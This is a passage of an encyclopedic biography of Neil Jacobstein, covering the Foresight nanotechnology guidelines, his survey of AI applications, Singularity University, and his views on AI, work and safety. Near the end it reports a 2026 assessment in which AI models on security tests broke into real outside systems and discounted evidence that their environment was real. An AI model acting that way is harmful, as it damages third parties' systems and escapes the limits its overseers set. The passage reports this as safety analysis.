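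Professionals earn points for considering a product's effects over its whole life and for keeping replicator designs secure. Companies earn points for encrypted instructions and audit trails. The government scorecard includes clear rules for inspectors, legal liability for misuse, and insurance discounts for developers who follow the guidelines, which grew out of Joy's suggestion.

The scores are easy to understand but a poor measure of safety. Every item counts equally, so a company could score zero for preventing replication in nature and still get 35 out of 40. Users also score themselves. Version 4 was meant to start a discussion about compliance, and Jacobstein expected more precise scoring to follow.

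### Protection against deliberate misuse

The safeguards against accidents work only if the builder wants them. Someone making a weapon could leave out the vitamin, the encryption and the termination date. Jacobstein acknowledged in version 6 that a determined and sophisticated adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls.

Joy proposed giving up the technology. The environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama joined him in calling for a moratorium, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004). The guidelines counter that a ban obeyed by 99.99 percent of developers would leave the technology to the other 0.01 percent. Carbon, the main raw material, is available everywhere, so governments could not control it as they control uranium. The participants did not endorse any treaty.

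But this argument also applies to voluntary rules. If 99.99 percent of developers followed the guidelines, the remaining 0.01 percent would be just as dangerous. To address this, Jacobstein proposed adding laws, monitoring and an "immune system" of devices that could detect and disable hostile replicators. Continued open research would give responsible developers a chance to build these defences first.

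He openly acknowledged the plan's weaknesses. Attackers might turn an immune system against itself, as happens in autoimmune disease, and each side would keep adapting to the other. The defence might also need replicators to respond quickly enough, which would bring back the machines that the manufacturing rules avoid. The case for continued research therefore depends on defenders staying ahead, which the guidelines give no strong reason to expect.

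Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and entrepreneur, analysed the guidelines in a July 2005 lecture and proposed a "geoethical" alternative. Jacobstein lists her among the people whose comments he used for version 5.

### Adoption and Jacobstein's position at Foresight

The Monterey group wanted organisations that paid for nanotechnology research to adopt the guidelines. Its model was the US National Institutes of Health's rules on recombinant DNA, which privately funded laboratories followed voluntarily. But unlike Foresight, the Institutes could set conditions for their grants, which paid for much of the research in their field.

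The guidelines reached policymakers. Merkle attached them to his testimony to Congress in June 1999, and Forrest cited them at a Senate discussion in April 2006. When Congress ordered the Academy's review in 2003, it asked about self-replicating machines, their release into nature, encryption and defensive technologies. The order does not mention the guidelines, which cover all four topics, so their influence on it is uncertain.

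Foresight's documents do not name any company, laboratory or government that adopted the rules. Jacobstein wrote in 2006 that open discussion of long-term risks and regulation had "made acceptance difficult". According to Foresight's history, work on the guidelines ended in April 2006. Version 6, still marked as a draft, is in its online archive. The technology they were written for does not exist yet, so nobody has tested them in practice.

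Jacobstein worked closely with Foresight as IMM's chairman, led its workshops on the guidelines and spoke at its conferences. Peterson was Foresight's president in November 2003 (Foresight Institute, 2003), and *Nanotechnology Think Tank Appoints Scott Mize President* (Foresight Institute, 2004) announced her successor. J. Storrs Hall was president by the time of Foresight's 2010 conference. Foresight's pages list no office for Jacobstein, who was president of Singularity University.

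## Stanford, Singularity University and his views on AI, from 2005

As Teknowledge shrank, Jacobstein began to survey what other people had built with AI, and later to teach it.

### The survey of AI applications

In July 2005 Jacobstein co-chaired the 17th conference on Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence (IAAI) in Pittsburgh with Bruce Porter of the University of Texas. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, runs the conference to report on AI in practical use. Jacobstein's biographies call him the chair, but Massa's *AAAI-05 Technical Program Schedule* (2005) lists both men as co-chairs.

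In the preface to AAAI's conference proceedings (2005), Jacobstein and Porter pointed out that every paper on a working system included measurements of the benefits of using AI. They also wanted more attention for genetic programming, in which a computer varies a set of programs at random, keeps the ones that do best and repeats the process. In *Guest Editors' Introduction* (2006), they presented six of the conference papers to readers of *AI Magazine*, including three on systems already in use.

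At the 2006 conference in Boston, Jacobstein gave a talk on 362 applications from the conference's 18 years. According to the abstract on AAAI's conference page, their tasks included planning, diagnosis and risk assessment, in fields from space flight to palaeontology. He concluded that none of them had general intelligence, but each showed how developers could write down and use people's problem-solving knowledge.

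Jacobstein's total of 362 almost certainly included some systems that were not yet in use. In its press release, AAAI (2006) added that year's six award winners to a combined 354 earlier winners and "emerging applications", its term for systems still under development. That makes 360, which is close to Jacobstein's total.

IBM's system for checking hardware designs had saved more than $100 million in ten years. A help desk system at General Electric had saved an estimated $44.5 million between 2000 and 2005, because staff solved more problems by telephone and sent out fewer technicians.

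But a survey of papers that a conference chose for their success cannot show how often AI projects succeed. AAAI thought companies kept many more successes secret from competitors. There were also failures that nobody wrote up. A report that Jacobstein co-wrote in 2022 quotes an estimate that 87 percent of AI projects never get past the experimental stage.

Reid Smith, a member of the 2006 programme committee, reviewed the same conferences in a lecture ten years later (Smith, 2016). He described how applications had moved from rule-based expert systems to deep learning, with many systems combining several techniques. Jacobstein's conclusion fits the rule-based systems better, because a deep learning system finds patterns in examples and so can solve problems that nobody knows how to put into rules.

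### Stanford

Jacobstein was a senior research fellow in Stanford's Reuters Digital Vision Program in 2006–2007, according to his INKtalks biography. He was still at Teknowledge. AAAI's page for the July 2006 conference lists him as the company's chief executive, and AAAI's 2007 committee list still has him there.

He was a Distinguished Visiting Scholar at Media X, a Stanford programme for companies interested in the university's research. His Aspen Institute profile gives the dates as 2007 to 2022. The post was not a professorship. He worked on augmented decision systems, software meant to improve a person's decisions without replacing the person.

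His page at mediaX lists no papers or software on the subject, and he seems to have presented his ideas mainly in talks and interviews. In a podcast with the consulting firm Metis Strategy, he discussed how AI could make up for the mental shortcuts that lead people to make mistakes.

He gave more practical advice in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the New Zealand investment bank Forsyth Barr (Bowley, Ibbotson and Jacobstein, 2022). The report recommends giving AI the parts of a job that depend on data and leaving difficult conversations with customers to people. For example, an insurer might use a program to estimate the cost of a claim while an employee deals with the claimant.

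The three authors concede that this division "may not be necessary in the long run". If a program's decisions become better than a person's, letting the person overrule it may make the results worse. Accuracy would then no longer support augmentation, and the case for it would have to rest on accountability or on people's wish to deal with other people.

### Singularity University

Peter Diamandis and the inventor Ray Kurzweil founded Singularity University in 2008 at NASA's research park in Silicon Valley. The name refers to the singularity, a predicted time when technology, especially AI, will advance so fast that nobody can foresee the results. Foresight Institute's *nanotechnology and the wildcard of advanced software* lists Jacobstein among the speakers at an earlier conference on the singularity, probably in 2007, with the investor Peter Thiel and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

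The main course was a ten-week summer programme. Students heard about several technologies and then worked in teams on projects that might improve the lives of a billion people within a decade. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in the first class, in 2009, according to a 2013 copy of Wikipedia's *Singularity University*. Shorter courses taught executives how the same technologies might affect their companies.

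Jacobstein was a founding faculty member. He taught AI and robotics with Raj Reddy, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Two of Jacobstein's nanotechnology colleagues, Merkle and Freitas, ran the nanotechnology track.

The teaching centred on "exponential technologies", which Jacobstein defined as those that double in price performance every 18 to 24 months. If T is the doubling time in years, then after t years a dollar buys this many times as much:

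G = 2^(t/T)

Something that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in ten years, and something that doubles every 18 months grows about 100-fold. The school urged companies to prepare early because a product that costs a hundred times too much today could be affordable in a decade.

Computing has often improved at this kind of rate. Jacobstein also applied the idea to robotics, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, and expected the results to help with food, water and energy. But cheaper computing does not automatically make pipes, land or labour cheaper, and companies can be slow to adopt technology that is already cheap. In 2022 he and his co-authors estimated that worldwide adoption of AI and robotics averaged in the low single-digit percentages.

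Jacobstein was president of Singularity University from October 2010 to October 2011. When Rob Nail, a biotechnology entrepreneur, took over as chief executive, the school announced that Jacobstein would continue as co-chair of the AI and robotics track and become director of executive academics. Kurzweil thanked him for his leadership, but the announcement does not mention any particular decision or achievement. During 2011 the school ran the summer and executive programmes and a course on medicine, and a group there started Matternet, a drone delivery company.

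Singularity University was a nonprofit when Jacobstein ran it, and became a for-profit company in 2013. It raised $32 million from investors in 2018, the same year that *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported allegations of discrimination, sexual harassment by a teacher, and theft aided by an executive. Some faculty also complained about the company's focus on profit. By then Jacobstein taught there but no longer ran the company.

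Singularity University left NASA's site for Santa Clara in 2019. In early 2021, COVID-19 spread among participants at a largely unmasked event that Diamandis led in Santa Monica. Aaron Vaccaro has been president of the company, now called Singularity, since 2023. In recent years it has held summits in countries including Spain, Brazil and India. It still sells executive courses and has never been an accredited university.

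### AI and work

In *The Future of Work*, an essay for *Pacific Standard* magazine apparently from 2015, Jacobstein accepted that AI would create many jobs but warned that it might destroy white-collar jobs faster, at least in the short term. In the longer term, AI might also do many of the new jobs better and more cheaply. People who worked with AI would also produce much more, so employers might need fewer of them.

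The last point depends on demand. If each worker produces p times as much and customers buy q times as much, the number of workers needed changes by a factor of:

L = q / p

If AI doubles an accountant's output and lower prices lead customers to buy 50 percent more accounting, firms need only 75 percent as many accountants (1.5 / 2). If customers instead buy 150 percent more, firms need 25 percent more accountants (2.5 / 2). Jacobstein's warning therefore holds only if productivity grows faster than demand across the whole economy, or if AI also takes over the new work. He gave no figures for either.

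Probably no one could have given reliable figures. *The impact of artificial intelligence on jobs and work in New Zealand* casts doubt on attempts to measure how many jobs AI would displace. It says it is safe to predict that people will still be working for the foreseeable future, and that AI and related technologies will affect many of their working lives. This is a good objection to precise forecasts, but it doesn't apply to Jacobstein, who did not make one. According to his speaker page at OpenExO, he expects millions of new jobs and thinks the important question is their ratio to the jobs lost. Neither claim includes a specific number or a date, so neither can be proved wrong in 2026.

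His remedy was a basic income for people without jobs. He thought the new technologies would create so much wealth that the cost would be little more than a rounding error. Paying $12,000 a year to 30 million people in the United States in 2015 would have cost $360 billion, or about 2 percent of an economy of roughly $18 trillion. Paying 100 million people would have cost $1.2 trillion, or almost 7 percent, which would be negligible only if the economy also grew a great deal.

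He thought the tax system was a more serious obstacle, because companies could move their profits abroad and voters already disliked the tax rates. Some people would object to giving money to the "lazy". Others would worry about the self-esteem of people without jobs, which Jacobstein thought mattered less than feeding their children. He suggested society could use some of the new wealth to pay for and honour work such as looking after children and old people.

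This part of the argument is stronger than the forecast, because Jacobstein separates three things that jobs provide: money, a reason to contribute, and self-esteem and company. A basic income replaces only the money. But the plan depends on governments being able to tax the gains, and he did not explain how they would.

### Companies and self-driving cars

In the Forsyth Barr report, Bowley and colleagues warned companies that continuing without AI might be their greatest financial risk. They surveyed large New Zealand companies (58, according to the NZ Herald). More than 60 percent had invested in AI, but only one in seven had a defined strategy for it, and very few had senior managers who regularly used it to help make decisions. No company reported that AI had done it more harm than good.

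The survey shows that companies had been cautious, but not that caution had harmed them. Jacobstein also stood to gain from the advice, since he worked as a consultant and speaker on AI and the report recommends that companies bring in outside consultants and hold workshops.

The report also defends self-driving cars. It points out that human drivers kill 1.3 million people a year, often because they are drunk or distracted, while software is neither and can learn from the mistakes of every car that runs it. It adds that self-driving cars have rarely killed anyone. But there are few such cars, and most of the systems in 2022 still had a human driver to step in, so the small number of deaths proves little. The report does not give deaths per kilometre on similar roads, which would be the useful comparison.

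### AI risks and safeguards

In January 2015 Jacobstein joined more than 40 AI researchers at a workshop in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. He signed a letter there that called for research on four safety problems. A pump that gives insulin to a diabetic patient can illustrate them:

| Research area | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The program follows its specification | The pump gives the dose that its formula requires |
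| Validation | The specification has the effects people want | The formula allows for exercise, so the dose is not too high |
| Security | Nobody can tamper with the system | A hacker cannot change the dose |
| Control | People can regain control if it misbehaves | A nurse can stop the pump even if the software fails |

Verification alone is not enough, because a program can follow a bad specification perfectly. Jacobstein returned to this problem in 2022, when he and his co-authors wrote that they thought an AI was much more likely to misunderstand what people wanted than to turn malicious. They recommended that developers test all but the most limited systems in a sandbox, an isolated environment, before giving them access to the outside world. They were firmest about systems connected to life support.

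They also considered whether an AI might change its own objectives. No system did this in 2022, they wrote, but it was possible "in the decades ahead". Their example was a resource management system that adopted harsher climate targets than people would accept. If it were connected to the electricity grid, it could do great damage without any ill will. They described safeguards including encrypted and duplicated controls, and several barriers between the AI and outside information and power networks.

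The report quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker for the opposing view. He compares the fear that intelligent robots will enslave people to a fear that jet planes will start carrying off cattle because they fly better than eagles. He argues that greater intelligence gives a machine no reason to seek power, because being clever is different from wanting something.

Pinker's argument works against the idea that an AI will spontaneously want to dominate people, but not against the worry about misunderstood instructions, where people have given the machine an objective and the danger lies in how it pursues it. The argument is a stronger objection to the climate example, because Bowley and colleagues do not explain why the system would replace its targets. Their story would be more convincing if the system's owners had specified the targets badly.

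Events in 2026 seem to support the warning about sandboxes more than the timetable. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's AI models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on with their tasks. They had not rewritten their objectives, but they were already pursuing tasks in ways their developers did not want, rather than decades later.

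The cases also show that the proposed safeguard, a sandbox, protects the outside world only if people set it up correctly. One mistake may also defeat several barriers at once, as with the layered controls in the Foresight Guidelines.

People still disagree about how much such incidents matter. Jerry Kaplan, another AI veteran, discussed the behaviour of rogue AI agents in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, an interview with Lehmann (2026), and maintained that predictions of doom were mistaken. Jacobstein does not clearly belong to either side. He takes the possibility of superintelligence seriously, but in 2015 he called himself optimistic, and he has never proposed stopping AI research.

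In 2022 he and his co-authors called it "vital" for companies and nations to invest more in AI, partly to keep up with competitors. They warned against both regulation that made a country uncompetitive and innovation that led to "amoral disasters". They supported professional guidelines but expected some developers to ignore them. They also wanted suppliers to be responsible for what their AI did, as dog owners are responsible if their dogs bite someone.

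These positions are in tension, because the more countries race to build AI, the less time they have for the testing that the report recommends. The report recognises this in military AI, where the rules required a human decision before a potentially lethal attack. It expresses doubt that people could always react fast enough, and adds that defensive systems may have to be as powerful as offensive ones. It calls for international standards but does not suggest how countries could check that their rivals are following them.

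Their description of current AI was badly out of date in less than five years. In February 2022 they wrote that AI systems addressed only narrow problems and showed little sign of even a five-year-old's broad intelligence. They added that this would change, but did not predict when. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an International Monetary Fund meeting that the early stages of the singularity had begun. He based this on AI's work at the frontier of science, some of it done without human direction (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). Jacobstein had been right that AI would not stay narrow.

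The Forsyth Barr report appears to be Jacobstein's last dated public statement on AI, and he does not seem to have published anything on the subject in 2025 or 2026. By April 2024 his speaker agency, Leading Authorities, was offering talks by him on generative AI.

### Advisory work and present roles

In 2016 Jacobstein became a founding member of the editorial board of the research journal *Science Robotics*, according to his biography at XPRIZE, a foundation that runs technology competitions. He reviewed papers there for two three-year terms.

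He also served from 2015 to 2021 on a US National Academies committee for earth and life studies, a return to the field of his first degree. An older Aspen biography gives the term as 2015–2018, so the Academies probably renewed it. In 2020 he joined the Academies' strategic planning committee.

His work with the Aspen Institute, which holds seminars for leaders, began in 1999, when he became a Henry Crown Fellow. He has moderated many of its seminars and is a founding board member of its New Zealand branch.

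Sources disagree about his present post at Singularity. His Aspen profile describes him as a member of the AI and robotics faculty and its former chair. Leading Authorities still called him chairman in April 2024, as did OpenExO's page in August 2026. But OpenExO's page also lists him at Media X, which he left in 2022, so it is outdated and poor evidence. He is most likely still on the faculty but no longer its chair. The Aspen profile also lists him as the current chair of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing.
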